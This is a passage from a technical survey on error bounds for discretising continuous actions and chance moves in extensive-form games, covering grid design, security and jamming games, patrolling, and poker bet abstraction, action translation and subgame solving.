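Theorem 2 and Corollary 3 weight each chance error by the probability that play reaches it, so the weighted errors depend on the players' strategies. Kroer and Sandholm describe Corollary 3 in their conclusion as independent of the equilibrium, but just below the corollary they say that both bounds depend on the strategy profile unless one takes a maximum over the players' actions. The payoff error already includes that maximum, so if there is no chance error, as in the ten-point example, the bound is the same for every equilibrium.

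With chance errors, the bound can be wrong without the maximum. Suppose the transmitter can also send the message by courier for a guaranteed payoff of 7.9. In the discretised game the radio earns at most 7.7, so the transmitter always uses the courier. The equilibrium then never reaches the chance moves, and weights taken from it make the bound zero. But in the continuous game the transmitter can gain 0.1 by using the radio at full power. The weights have to allow for any action the deviating player might take, and taking the maximum over the transmitter's actions brings the bound back to 1.2.

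### Continuous chance moves

Chance can also draw an outcome, such as the noise in a measurement, from a continuous range. The discretised game then needs a probability for each grid point. If each point is assigned the total probability of its cell, there is no error at the chance move itself.

The payoff error tends to be smaller for a chance outcome than for a player's action, because it is an average over the cell instead of a maximum. Suppose chance draws a number uniformly from [0, 1], payoffs have Lipschitz constant 4, and the grid consists of the midpoints of ten equal cells. The average distance to the grid is then 0.025, so the payoff error is at most 0.1 and the bound is 0.2, half the bound that Theorem 2 gives for a player's action. The direct argument no longer applies as it stands, because chance produces outcomes between grid points, where the lifted strategies may earn more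 or less than in the discretised game.

Noisy signals add another source of error because they affect what a player should believe. Suppose a rival transmits at high or low power, and an observer sees only a reading x between 0 and 1. The reading has density 2x after high power and 2(1 − x) after low power. The observer earns 10 for guessing the power level correctly, and the rival's payoff is constant.

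Ignoring the rival's strategy, a reading of x gives high power a weight of x and low power a weight of 1 − x. The discretised game replaces x with the midpoint m of its cell, so the chance error at the observer's information set is 2|x − m|. With ten cells this error averages 0.05 whatever the rival does, and the bound is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. If the rival uses high power 55 per cent of the time, the observer should guess "high" exactly when the reading is above 0.45. That threshold is the midpoint of a cell, so the discretised game treats both guesses as equally good throughout that cell. The observer loses 0.025 on average by guessing the same way throughout the cell, which is a twentieth of the bound.

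Kroer and Sandholm say their bounds apply immediately to jamming games with noisy signals, but Definition 1, taken literally, excludes this example. The observer's information set for a given reading contains a node after high power and a node after low power. These nodes lie below separate chance moves, while the visible-action condition requires them to lie below the same one. The abstraction argument still works if the same grid is used for the readings after both power levels, because every node in an information set then rounds to the same abstract information set.

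Private valuations are another kind of continuous chance move, each observed by only one player. *Incentivizing Data Trading via Profit Reallocation* (2026) divides the range of valuations in a sequential trading game into cells, solves the resulting finite game exactly, and lets each trader act on the cell that contains their valuation. *Profit Reallocation Mechanisms in Tree-based Data Trading* (2026) proves that an algorithm of this kind finds an ε-approximate equilibrium in time polynomial in the number of traders, 1/ε, the width of the range and a constant K₀. The theorem assumes that the logarithm of each valuation's density is Lipschitz continuous with constant K₀, which limits how much the density can vary within a cell. If K₀ is 2 and a cell is 0.1 wide, for example, the density varies by a factor of at most e^0.2, or about 1.22.

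Gaussian noise is unbounded, so a finite set of equal-sized cells cannot cover its range. *Equilibrium Learning in Unbounded Stochastic Games with Gaussian Transitions* (Mavroforas and Roosta, 2026) addresses this for games where everyone sees the current state and the next state depends on the players' actions plus Gaussian noise. It divides a large box of states into cells, assigns each cell the probability that the next state lands in it, and represents everything outside the box by one extra state. Payoffs are bounded and discounted over time, so rare visits outside the box matter little.

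They rely on an earlier result by Saldi and colleagues. For any ε and any closed, bounded region of starting states, an equilibrium of the finite game gives an ε-Nash equilibrium from every state in that region if the grid is fine enough and the box is large enough. Unlike Theorem 2, this result gives no formula for calculating ε from a given grid. The errors in belief from the jamming example do not arise here, because the players always know the state.

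## Where to put the points

In *A Study of Discrete Link Jamming Games*, Peng and Scholtz (1986) asked which two power levels a radio should use if it can only switch between two. Anyone designing a grid faces a similar question. Theorem 2 and Corollary 3 apply to any grid, so the designer can look for the one with the smallest bound. Kroer and Sandholm (2015) set this up as an optimisation problem.

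### Points and boundaries

For an interval from α to β, the designer first fixes the number of points, k. The unknowns are the points a₁ ≤ a₂ ≤ … ≤ a_k and the k − 1 boundaries between them, where g_l lies between a_l and a_{l+1}. Actions between a_l and g_l round down to a_l, and actions between g_l and a_{l+1} round up to a_{l+1}. The designer chooses all the points and boundaries in the game together to minimise the error bound.

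One boundary per gap is enough if the error grows with the distance between an action and its grid point. Kroer and Sandholm call such an error function monotonic. The best grid point for each action must be the one just below or just above it. If rounding down is best for one action, it must also be best for every action between that one and the lower grid point, and likewise for rounding up.

A payoff of a(1 − a) breaks the assumption that error grows with distance. With grid points at 0, 0.5 and 0.9, the best substitute for 0.1 is 0.9, the farthest of the three, because it has exactly the same payoff. A designer can still use a Lipschitz constant times the distance as an error bound, because that bound grows with distance whatever the payoffs.

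The constraints on points and boundaries are all linear, but the error function could have almost any shape. Even with a single point, the general problem is as hard as minimising an arbitrary function, so efficient methods need further assumptions.

### Equal cells for Lipschitz payoffs

Suppose every payoff and chance probability below an interval is Lipschitz continuous, and the designer uses only the Lipschitz constants to bound the errors. Suppose also that any continuous chance move has a uniform distribution. Kroer and Sandholm's Theorem 4 states that the best grid then has

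a_l = α + (l − ½)(β − α)/k and g_l = α + l(β − α)/k.

The points are the midpoints of k equal cells. For five points on [0, 1], these are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, with boundaries between cells at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8.

For a player's move, the error is proportional to δ, the largest distance between an action and its grid point. Each point covers a length of at most 2δ, so k points can cover the interval [α, β] only if δ is at least (β − α)/(2k). Dividing the interval into k equal cells and placing a point at the middle of each achieves this minimum, which is 0.1 for five points on [0, 1]. The grid 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 has a δ of 0.125, because half the length each end point could cover lies outside the interval. With a Lipschitz constant of 4, Theorem 2 gives a bound of 0.8 for the equal cells and 1 for the other grid.

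For a chance move, the error depends on the average distance to the grid point. The k grid points and the boundaries of their cells cut the interval into 2k pieces, each running from a grid point to the edge of its cell. Integrating the distance over a piece of length d gives d²/2. Since the lengths have a fixed sum, the sum of their squares, and so the average distance, is smallest when all the pieces are equal.

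This argument depends on the distribution being uniform. If chance picks a number below 0.5 with probability 0.9, and is uniform within each half, four equal cells give an average distance of 0.0625. Using three equal cells in the lower half and one in the upper half reduces it to 0.05.

The theorem also takes the number of points in each interval as given. Suppose a game has two successive continuous moves on [0, 1], with Lipschitz constants 4 and 1, and the discretised game allows at most 100 combinations of points. Using ten points for each move gives a bound of 4/10 + 1/10 = 0.5. Using twenty points for the move with the larger constant and five for the other lowers the bound to 4/20 + 1/5 = 0.4.

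The uniform grid minimises the bound, but not necessarily the loss. In the game where a seeker pays a hider the distance between them, the five-point uniform grid limits the hider to positions between 0.1 and 0.9. The hider earns 0.4 in equilibrium and could gain another 0.1 by moving to 0. The grid 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 has a larger bound but loses nothing, because it includes both ends, which are the hider's best positions.

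### Payoffs whose shape is known

A designer who knows more about the payoffs than their Lipschitz constant can often do better with an uneven grid. Suppose a player's payoff rises from 0 to 0.5 as the action goes from 0 to 0.5, then rises three times as steeply, reaching 2 at an action of 1. Suppose also that the grid can have only two points.

| | Uniform grid | Uneven grid |
|---|---|---|
| Points | 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.5 and 0.83 |
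| Boundary | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Largest payoff error | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Bound from the payoff's actual shape | 1.5 | 1 |
| Bound from the Lipschitz constant (3) alone | 1.5 | 3 |

The payoffs at the uneven grid's points are evenly spaced, at 0.5 and 1.5, so the grid has finer resolution where the payoff changes fastest. The uniform grid is the better choice for someone who knows only the Lipschitz constant, because the payoff could then rise steeply anywhere.

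Spacing the payoffs evenly works for a single increasing payoff function, but most games have many leaves, and their payoffs may change fastest in different places. If the same action could also lead to a leaf where the payoff rises steeply up to 0.5 and gently afterwards, the uniform grid would again be best.

Kroer and Sandholm point out that, under mild conditions, the best grid takes polynomial time to find if the error is a convex function of the points and boundaries. Convexity means that averaging two grids never gives a larger error than the average of their errors. Maxima, sums and integrals preserve convexity, so it is enough to check that the errors at the leaves and chance nodes are convex. The condition is still demanding, because even if the payoff is just a², the error between a point a and a boundary g above it is g² − a², which is convex in g but concave in a. The designer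 then needs either a convex upper bound on the error or a change of scale. For example, if all the payoffs are linear in a², measuring actions by their squares makes the problem linear.

Errors from different parts of the tree also have to be combined. Kroer and Sandholm give each node an error variable and use linear inequalities to impose the same maxima and weighted sums as in the payoff error. Minimising the variable at the root then minimises the bound. If the error at each interval depends only on that interval and those below it, each interval with no other continuous interval above it can be solved as a separate problem, together with everything below it.

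With piecewise linear payoffs the problem is NP-hard, because step functions can encode the 2014 paper's problem of choosing which k actions to keep. For players' moves, Kroer and Sandholm solve it with a mixed-integer program, which combines yes-or-no variables with continuous ones:

1. Collect every place in the interval where a payoff or probability function changes slope. These places divide the interval into pieces.
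2. For each point and each boundary, introduce one yes-or-no variable per piece. Exactly one of them must be "yes", and the point or boundary must lie in that piece.
3. For each leaf, calculate the payoff at every point and boundary from the straight line for the chosen piece. A large constant M switches off the constraints for the other pieces.
4. Require the leaf's error variable to be at least the payoff difference between each point and the edge of its cell, and combine these variables up the tree as before.

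The example with two slopes needs six binary variables, since it has two pieces, two points and one boundary. In the printed constraints, M mistakenly multiplies the binary variable instead of one minus that variable, so they switch off the line for the chosen piece and enforce the lines for all the others.

The program leaves out continuous chance moves because their errors are quadratic even when payoffs are linear, as the d²/2 above shows. It can handle curved payoffs approximately by replacing them with linear pieces. If the pieces match every payoff to within η, each payoff difference is off by at most 2η, so the bound is off by at most 4η.

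### Robust policies

One of the three applications Kroer and Sandholm proposed for their bounds concerns Markov decision processes, in which a decision maker moves between states with certain probabilities and collects rewards. Estimates of those probabilities may be wrong, and a treatment plan that is best for an average diabetes patient may harm many others. Chen and Bowling, in *Tractable Objectives for Robust Policy Optimization*, turn the choice of policy into a zero-sum game. Chance draws, say, 1,000 possible settings of the parameters, an adversary picks the 100 that are worst for the policy, and chance selects one of those. An equilibrium policy does well on average over roughly the worst tenth of cases.

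The sampling gives the adversary a finite set of choices. Kroer and Sandholm argue that, with a bound on discretisation, the adversary could choose from a continuous range instead. Such a game meets the prototype condition if the parameters change only rewards and probabilities, not the available actions. It also meets the hidden-action condition, because the decision maker never sees the parameters. Theorem 2 also requires perfect recall, so the policy must be able to use the whole history, not just the current state.

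The bound may be weak. Suppose a treatment lasts 20 steps, each worth at most 1. It fails at each step with probability 0.1 + 0.2θ, where the adversary picks θ between 0 and 1. With ten grid points, rounding θ changes the failure probability by up to 0.01, a chance error of 0.02 per step. The chance moves alone can add 2 × 20 × 0.02 × 20 = 16 to the bound, although the whole treatment is worth at most 20. *Learning to Be Cautious* still uses Chen and Bowling's sampling method, with neural networks representing the uncertainty.

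### Security games

In a security game, a defender commits to a random patrol, and an attacker observes the probabilities before choosing a target. *Playing Repeated Stackelberg Games with Unknown Opponents* (Marecki, Tesauro and Segal, 2012) gives an example with two airport terminals. The defender does best by patrolling terminal 1 with probability 0.6. The attacker is then indifferent between the terminals, and the defender earns 4.8 if the attacker chooses terminal 1. If the defender patrols terminal 1 with a slightly higher probability, the attacker switches to terminal 2 and the defender gets about −0.8.

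Marecki and colleagues restrict the patrol probabilities to multiples of 1/K. With K = 2, the best choice is an even split, which earns 4.5. They give no bound on the error, but note that it rarely appears in practice and that real guards can follow probabilities only approximately anyway.

This game meets the prototype condition if we treat the patrol probability as a continuous action that the attacker sees. Whichever target the attacker chooses, the payoffs are linear in that probability. With three or more terminals, the range for one probability depends on the others, so the designer would have to express each as a share of the probability not yet assigned.

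However, Theorem 2 is about Nash equilibrium, while in security games the defender usually seeks the best commitment against an attacker who responds optimally. Suppose the attacker responds as the defender wants only if the patrol probability is between 0.56 and 0.64. A grid with points at 0.55 and 0.65 has no point in this range. The Nash bound can still be small, because it relies on the assumption that the attacker responds to 0.6 as if it were one of the grid points.

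Uncertainty about the attacker adds continuous chance moves. In *Approximation Methods for Infinite Bayesian Stackelberg Games*, Kiekintveld, Marecki and Tambe let the attacker's payoffs follow continuous distributions. Each target has two payoffs, one if the attacker is caught and one if not. Ten targets therefore have 20 payoffs, and a grid with ten points for each would have 10²⁰ combinations. The paper instead samples attackers at random, which gives the right equilibrium in the limit but no bound for a finite sample. The uniform-grid theorem would cover the paper's uniform distributions but not its Gaussian ones.

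### Radio jamming

The proposed jamming application starts from the model in *Power Napping with Loud Neighbors* (DeBruhl, Kroer and colleagues, 2014). A sender and a jammer each choose whether to sleep or transmit, on which channel and at what power, and every transmission drains a limited battery. The game is zero-sum and lasts a fixed number of rounds. DeBruhl and colleagues solve a linear program for each combination of energy levels, and the computation grows with the square of the number of actions, so finer power levels quickly make the game slow to solve.

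Continuous power levels break the prototype condition, because a player who has used 0.7 of a battery cannot use another 0.5. Kroer and Sandholm suggest padding the tree with dummy actions. Alternatively, each player can choose a fraction of the energy they have left. Every choice of power then leads to the same range of later choices, and the power used still varies smoothly with the fractions. The payoffs must also vary smoothly with power, which rules out models where a message gets through only above a sharp threshold.

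### Patrols on a network

Kroer and Sandholm also credit Basilico and Gatti's *Automated Abstractions for Patrolling Security Games* (2011) with bounds for a specialised class of finite games. In these games, a patroller moves around a network while a hidden intruder watches and chooses when to attack a target. An attack takes a certain number of turns and fails if the patroller visits the target during that time.

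The abstraction removes locations that merely connect two others. If location 6 lies between 4 and 7, a single action takes the patroller from 4 through 6 to 7. This makes the game smaller, but the patroller can no longer turn back at 6, and a watching intruder may exploit that. Basilico and Gatti therefore distinguish two kinds of acceptable abstraction:

- **Lossless.** The removals must not make any attack worthwhile that was not worthwhile before. The patroller's equilibrium payoff is then at least as high as in the original game.
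- **Lossy.** The removals must only leave no target open to an attack that is certain to succeed. Basilico and Gatti give no guarantee about the patroller's payoff.

So neither kind has a numerical ε. The lossless guarantee is also relative to a restricted original game, in which the patroller's next move depends only on the current location. In the abstract game, a patroller travelling from location 4 to 7 in effect remembers at location 6 where they came from, so this game can give better strategies than the restricted original. On 100 random networks of about 50 locations, the best lossless setting roughly doubled the patroller's average payoff. The coarsest lossy abstractions cut computation by about 95 per cent, but gave lower average payoffs than the original game.

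Later work on patrolling does give numerical guarantees, by other means. *Solving Adversarial Patrolling Games with Bounded Error* presents an algorithm that finds a strategy within any chosen ε of the best possible, even when strategies can depend on the whole history. Klaška, Kučera and colleagues (2018), in *Automatic Synthesis of Efficient Regular Strategies in Adversarial Patrolling Games*, compute an upper limit on the protection any patrol could achieve and find that their strategies often come close to it.

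### Bounds in later use

No published work appears to have calculated the 2015 bound for a real problem. *Simultaneous incremental support adjustment and metagame solving* (2024) cites it as background. Similar bounds exist for simpler settings, usually with a uniform grid whose spacing depends on a Lipschitz constant.

*Computing Pure-Strategy Nash Equilibria in a Two-Party Policy Competition* (2025) studies a one-shot game in which two parties each choose a position from an interval. Its algorithm uses a grid with spacing h of at most ε/(4L) and looks for a pair of grid positions where neither party can gain more than 3Lh by moving to another grid point. Allowing moves to positions between grid points raises the possible gain by at most Lh, so any such pair is an ε-Nash equilibrium. With L = 2 and ε = 0.1, a spacing of 0.0125 is enough, which means 81 points on [0, 1].

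For a single decision maker facing uncertain probabilities, *Distributionally Robust Deep Q-Learning* (2025) gives an explicit bound based on the Lipschitz constant times the grid spacing. Its setting is close to the robust-policy application, except that its adversary chooses new probabilities at each step. For auctions, *Computing Bayes Nash Equilibrium Strategies in Auction Games* (2022) proves that discretising valuations and bids adds an error at most proportional to the grid spacing, so halving the spacing halves the bound. It does not give the size of the bound for a particular grid.

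## No-limit poker, where the conditions fail

The uniform-grid theorem does not apply to no-limit Texas hold'em because the game violates the prototype condition. A large bet leaves less money for later bets than a small one, so the subtrees after them are not copies of each other. A limited battery violates the condition in radio jamming for the same reason. The theorem does not apply even though bets can vary in steps of one chip, which are small enough to treat the range as continuous, and the final payoffs are linear in the size of each bet.

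### A raise that no longer exists

Kroer and Sandholm give an example in which the players have 2.5 chips each and one of them bets between 1 and 2. After a bet of 1, the opponent can raise by 1 to a total of 2, and the first player can call. After a bet of 2, the same raise would make the total 3, which is more than either player has. The subtree after the larger bet therefore matches only part of the subtree after the smaller one. The same is true of any two bets of different sizes.

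Padding with dummy actions, as in the jamming game, could make the shapes match, but Kroer and Sandholm consider it unclear how this would affect the bound. Much depends on the payoffs of the dummy actions. In the example, a raise by 1 is possible after any bet up to 1.5. If an impossible raise carries a penalty heavy enough that nobody chooses it, the payoff jumps at 1.5 and has no Lipschitz constant. It is better to treat an impossible raise as a bet of all the remaining chips. The total after a bet of *a* and a raise by 1 is then the smaller of *a* + 1 and 2.5, which changes by at most one chip for each one-chip change in *a*. This padding only duplicates a move the player already had, so it helps neither side in a two-player zero-sum game.

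Even if padding makes the theorem apply, its bound is too weak to be useful. In the Annual Computer Poker Competition, each player starts a hand with 200 big blinds, where the big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets. An opening bet can be anything from about 1 to 200 big blinds, and the payoffs have a Lipschitz constant of 1, so a uniform grid of *k* points gives a bound of 199/*k* big blinds per hand. A player who folds every hand loses only 0.75 big blinds per hand. A bound below that would require 266 grid points for the opening bet alone, or 133 with the direct argument that halves the bound, and each later bet would need its own grid.

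### Why programs space their bets by ratio

Poker programs use far fewer bets and space them very differently. Kroer and Sandholm describe a program that considered bets of 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.5, 2 and 5 times the pot, and all-in, meaning every remaining chip. At the start of a hand, all-in is about 133 times the pot. The first two points of a uniform seven-point grid from 0 to 133 would be 9.5 and 28.5 times the pot, so the grid would contain none of the bets that players normally make.

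Kroer and Sandholm suggest that the missing copies may explain the difference. Another reason is that the bound counts a chip the same whatever the size of the bet, while correct play depends on the ratio of the bet to the pot. A small game in *RL-CFR* (Li, Fang and Huang, 2024) illustrates this. Player one holds a king or a jack with equal probability, and player two always holds a queen. The pot contains 2 chips and each player has 2 left. Player one bets both chips with a king, and can bet both or check with a jack. In equilibrium, player one bets with a jack half the time, and player two calls a bet half the time.

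To see where these fractions come from, take the pot as the unit and let the bet be *x*. A bluff with the jack wins 1 if player two folds and loses *x* if player two calls. Player two makes bluffing break even by calling with probability *c*, where

(1 − *c*) · 1 = *c* · *x*, so *c* = 1/(1 + *x*).

Calling wins 1 + *x* against a jack and loses *x* against a king. Player one makes calling break even by betting with a jack *x*/(1 + *x*) times as often as with a king. This fraction and player two's calling frequency depend only on *x*, the ratio of the bet to the pot. If the bet grows from half the pot to the whole pot, player two should call 1/2 of the time instead of 2/3. If it grows from 100 to 100.5 times the pot, the right calling frequency stays close to 1 per cent.

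Extra bet sizes can also cause problems after the abstract game is solved, because many programs round small probabilities away before they play. Suppose a strategy folds with probability 0.4 and makes each of three similar bets with probability 0.2. A program that keeps only the most likely action will always fold, even though the strategy bets with probability 0.6. To avoid this, Brown, Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Hierarchical Abstraction, Distributed Equilibrium Computation, and Post-Processing*, group similar actions before rounding. Their program, Tartanian7, won the 2014 competition.

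### Interpreting a bet that is not on the grid

An opponent can bet an amount that the abstract game left out. The program must then choose which abstract bet to treat it as, a step called action translation. In *Probabilistic State Translation in Extensive Games with Large Action Sets* (2009), Schnizlein, Bowling and Szafron call the usual method hard translation. This method replaces the real bet with the closest abstract one, measuring closeness by ratio, so the border between two abstract bets *A* and *B* is √(*AB*).

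Suppose the pot is 100 chips, the players have 10,000 each, and the abstract game allows only a check, a bet of 100 and all-in. If a check counts as a bet of 1, the program treats any bet between 10 and 1,000 chips as a bet of 100. In the game with the king and the jack, it calls each of these bets half the time. An opponent with the king can bet 1,000 and win 600 chips on average, compared with 150 from a bet of 100. With the jack, the opponent can bluff for only 10 chips and win 45 on average. The opponent only needs to know which bets the program treats alike, not its strategy.

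Hard translation is the rounding rule that Theorem 2 uses to map a strategy back to the continuous game. The theorem does not rule out the losses above, because rounding a bet of 1,000 to 100 causes a payoff error of 900 chips.

Schnizlein and colleagues proposed soft translation, which chooses between the neighbouring abstract bets at random. Once the weights add up to one, a bet *x* between *A* and *B* counts as *A* with probability

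*A*(*B* − *x*) / [*A*(*B* − *x*) + *x*(*x* − *A*)].

They tested both methods in a game where each player started with $1,000 and the big blind was $2. One opponent ignored its cards. After the first three public cards, if the program had not bet, this opponent made the largest bet that hard translation would treat as a pot-sized bet. After the next card, it made the smallest bet that hard translation would treat as all-in. The program greatly underestimated the pot, so it folded too often. The opponent won $27.01 per hand against hard translation but lost $5.66 per hand against soft translation. By comparison, the winner of the previous year's competition had beaten the runner-up by $0.22 per hand.

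A more careful opponent bet large amounts with its best quarter of hands and small amounts with the rest. It won $5.42 per hand against hard translation and still won $1.50 against soft. In Leduc hold'em, where Schnizlein and colleagues could compute exploitability exactly, soft translation was less exploitable in either seat with all eight sets of bets they tried. With pot-sized and all-in bets, for example, the program's worst-case loss in the first seat was 1.44 chips per hand with hard translation and 0.92 with soft.

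### The pseudo-harmonic mapping

In their 2013 paper *Action Translation in Extensive-Form Games with Large Action Spaces*, Ganzfried and Sandholm argued that a translation rule should meet some basic requirements. A bet equal to *A* or *B* should always count as itself, and the probability of treating *x* as *A* should fall as *x* grows. Multiplying the pot and all the bets by the same number should leave that probability unchanged, and small changes in *x*, *A* or *B* should change it only slightly.

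Hard translation fails the last requirement at its border, and the soft formula fails it near zero. If *A* is 0 (a check), the soft formula treats every bet as *B*, however small.

Their own rule, the pseudo-harmonic mapping, follows from the calling frequencies in the simple betting game. Measure all bets in pots, and let *f* be the probability of treating *x* as *A*. The program then calls with probability 1/(1 + *A*) a fraction *f* of the time and with probability 1/(1 + *B*) otherwise. For the overall frequency to be right for the real bet,

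*f*/(1 + *A*) + (1 − *f*)/(1 + *B*) = 1/(1 + *x*).

Solving for *f* gives

*f* = (*B* − *x*)(1 + *A*) / [(*B* − *A*)(1 + *x*)].

For example, if the abstract bets are half the pot and twice the pot and the opponent bets the pot, then *A* = 0.5, *B* = 2 and *x* = 1, so

*f* = (1 × 1.5)/(1.5 × 2) = 1/2.

The program calls two thirds of half-pot bets and one third of double-pot bets, so it calls the real bet half the time, which is the correct frequency.

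The soft formula also gives 1/2 in this case, but the two rules can differ widely for small bets. Suppose the abstract bets are 1 and 100 chips into a pot of 100, and the opponent bets 10. Under the soft formula, the program treats this as a bet of 100 half the time, so it folds about 25 per cent of the time. It should fold only 9 per cent of the time, and because it folds too often, a bluff of 10 chips earns about 18 chips on average. Under the pseudo-harmonic mapping, the program treats the bet as 1 chip with probability 0.83 and folds at the right frequency.

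Ganzfried and Sandholm found that their mapping was significantly less exploitable than earlier ones and performed about as well against programs from the 2012 competition. They also found that a program can improve by including bets that are never optimal and leaving out some that are optimal. The simple betting game shows how including a bet that is never optimal can help. If each player has ten times the pot, player one's best bet is all-in, and player two should call it one time in eleven. If player two's abstract game contains only that bet, and player two treats every bet as all-in, a pot-sized bluff succeeds ten times in eleven and earns 0.82 times the pot on average. Including the pot-sized bet in the abstract game prevents this, although player one would never use it in equilibrium.

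The derivation matches the calling frequency only when the hand ends with the call. In real poker, more betting usually follows, and the program then continues with the wrong pot size in its abstract game. Kroer and Sandholm's bounds do not cover random translation either, which they left for future research.

### Measuring the damage with local best response

For several years nobody could tell how exploitable no-limit programs were, because finding a best response in the full game takes too much computation. In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, Lisý and Bowling (2016) introduced local best response, a method that gives a lower bound on exploitability with less computation. It plays against the program with full access to its strategy, keeping a probability for each of the 1,326 hands the program may hold and updating these by Bayes' rule after every action.

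When it has to act, the method looks only one move ahead and assumes that nobody bets again. If the pot is *P*, the amount needed to call is *c*, and the method considers adding a further *b*, it values the bet at

*f*·*P* + (1 − *f*)·[*w*(*P* + *b*) − (1 − *w*)(*c* + *b*)],

where *f* is now the probability that the program folds, and *w* is the chance of winning against the hands that it does not fold. For example, suppose the pot is 100, there is nothing to call, and a bet of 100 makes the program fold 40 per cent of the time. If the method wins 45 per cent of the remaining hands, the bet is worth 40 + 0.6 × (90 − 55) = 61. Checking is worth 55 if the chance of winning against all the program's hands is 55 per cent, so the method bets.

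Because local best response plays legal poker, a true best reply must win at least as much on average. The table gives local best response's winnings in thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand. Slumbot and Act1 finished second and third in the 2016 competition, and the two Hyperborean programs came from the University of Alberta. When local best response could bet, it did so only in the last two of the four betting rounds.

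| Program | Fold or call only | Also pot-sized and all-in bets | 56 bet sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1,048 | 4,040 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 721 | 3,852 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 522 | 4,020 | 3,763 |
| Act1 2016 | 407 | 2,597 | 3,302 |
| Program with no card abstraction | −424 | −536 | 2,403 |

All four competition programs could lose more than 3,180 mbb per hand, over four times the 750 that a player loses by always folding. The best three programs in 2016 had beaten each other by less than 24 mbb per hand. Act1 was the least exploitable of the four by this measure, although it had lost to Slumbot when they played each other.

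Most of the competition programs' losses came from grouping hands. Lisý and Bowling also ran the method against the Hyperborean programs using only the bets in those programs' own abstract games, so no bets had to be translated. It still won 4,743 and 4,789 mbb per hand.

The last program isolates the effect of restricting bet sizes, because it distinguished every hand but considered only pot-sized and all-in bets. It started with 100 big blinds. Against an opponent limited to the same bets, it could lose at most 90 mbb per hand. With 56 bet sizes available, local best response won 2,403 mbb per hand against hard translation and about 1,981 against soft translation. It still won 1,849 when it could only fold, call or choose from five bet sizes (the minimum, 2, 4 and 8 times the pot, and all-in). A strategy can therefore be close to equilibrium in a game restricted to the bet sizes it considers,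 yet very exploitable by an opponent who uses other sizes.

These figures can also be far too low. When local best response could make only the program's own bets, it lost 536 mbb per hand to a strategy that a true best reply would have beaten by 90. It also did much worse when it could bet from the first round, because it tended to bet too much before there was enough information about the program's cards. Against Hyperborean 2013, for example, its winnings fell from 5,062 to 619.

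### Solving a new subgame that contains the bet

Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, replaced translation with solving subgames during play. Their program begins with a blueprint, a strategy for the whole game that it gets by solving an abstraction. When the opponent makes a bet outside the abstraction, the program builds and solves a subgame that starts with that bet. It repeats this for each later unexpected bet, which is why the method is called nested subgame solving.

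The difficulty is that correct play in one part of the tree depends on the rest, as in Kuhn poker. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with a game in which only player one sees how a coin has landed. Player one can sell the coin, which earns 0.5 if it shows heads and loses 0.5 if it shows tails. Otherwise player two guesses the side, and player one loses 1 if the guess is right and wins 1 if it is wrong. Player two should guess heads 25 per cent of the time, which makes selling the coin and letting player two guess equally good for player one, whichever side it shows. If the two selling prices are swapped, player two should guess heads 75 per cent of the time, although the payoffs for guessing are unchanged.

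The simplest method assumes that the opponent has followed the blueprint so far. Suppose the blueprint has player one play three quarters of the time when the coin lands heads and half the time when it lands tails. Heads is then more likely when player two has to guess, so player two always guesses heads. Player one can then sell heads and play tails, which earns 0.75 on average instead of 0. Ganzfried and Sandholm had already proved in *Endgame Solving in Large Imperfect-Information Games* that solving endgames separately can produce highly exploitable strategies. In Brown and Sandholm's poker tests, the method often worked well, but in one case it raised exploitability from 41 to 397 mbb per hand.

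Safe methods give the opponent the option, at the start of the subgame, of taking a fixed payoff instead of entering. For each possible hand, this payoff equals the most that hand could have earned against the blueprint. The program then has to find a strategy that makes entering no better than taking the payoff. This guarantees that the new strategy is no more exploitable than the blueprint.

After an unexpected bet, however, the blueprint has no strategy to compare the new one with. Translation could supply one, but it would be a poor standard. Brown and Sandholm instead estimate what each of the opponent's hands is worth just before the bet, using only the bets in the blueprint's abstraction. They then look for a strategy under which the unexpected bet earns the opponent no more than each hand's estimated value.

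Safety is no longer guaranteed, but Brown and Sandholm prove a bound for two-player zero-sum games in which every action is public. Consider the least exploitable strategy that differs from the blueprint only in the subgames, and let Δ be the largest difference between an estimated value and the true value under that strategy. If the program maximises the smallest margin by which entering the subgame is worse for the opponent than the estimated value, its exploitability exceeds that strategy's by at most 2Δ.

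In the coin game, the correct values for player one are 0.5 with heads and −0.5 with tails. If the estimates are 0.6 and −0.6, Δ is 0.1 and the method has player two guess heads 20 per cent of the time. Player one then earns 0.6 by playing heads and −0.5 by selling tails, which averages 0.05, compared with the bound of 0.2. This bound, like those in Kroer and Sandholm's 2018 framework, is hard to evaluate in advance because calculating Δ requires the values under a strategy that nobody has computed.

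The method works because an abstraction can estimate values well even when its strategies are poor. In a two-round version of no-limit hold'em, an abstraction 0.02 per cent the size of the game put player two's expected winnings at 35 mbb per hand, when the correct figure was 37. But player one's strategy from the same abstraction could lose 112 mbb per hand, three times as much as correct play would.

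To compare nested subgame solving with translation, Brown and Sandholm allowed one player to bet 0.5, 0.75 or 1 times the pot, and left the 0.75 bet out of the other player's abstraction. Neither abstraction merged any hands. With translation by the pseudo-harmonic mapping, the player with the smaller abstraction could lose 1,465 mbb per hand. With nested subgame solving, that player could lose between 119 and 150 mbb per hand, depending on the version. Omitting a single bet halfway between two others was therefore enough to allow large losses under translation, even though the grid was fairly fine.

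The program Libratus used nested subgame solving from the third betting round onwards. In January 2017 it played 120,000 hands against four top professionals and won by 147 mbb per hand. It was the first program to beat top humans at two-player no-limit hold'em.

### Learning which bets to make

Nested subgame solving handles the opponent's bets, but the program still has to choose which bets to consider for itself. Brown and Sandholm point out in *Simultaneous Abstraction and Equilibrium Finding in Games* that it is hard to know which actions to include without solving the game, and the game is too large to solve without leaving some out. They add actions while solving the game, while Li and colleagues train a neural network to choose bet sizes.

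Their method, RL-CFR, gives the network the public cards, the chips, the positions and the earlier bets. The network chooses up to three bets between 0 and 5 times the pot, in addition to folding, calling and going all-in. The program then solves two small subgames, one with these bets and one with a standard set of 0.5, 1 and 2 times the pot. The network's reward is the value of the first subgame to the player to move, minus the value of the second, so it learns to choose bets that improve on the standard set. The choice depends only on public information, so the bets stay fixed while CFR runs. CFR might converge poorly if they changed between iterations.

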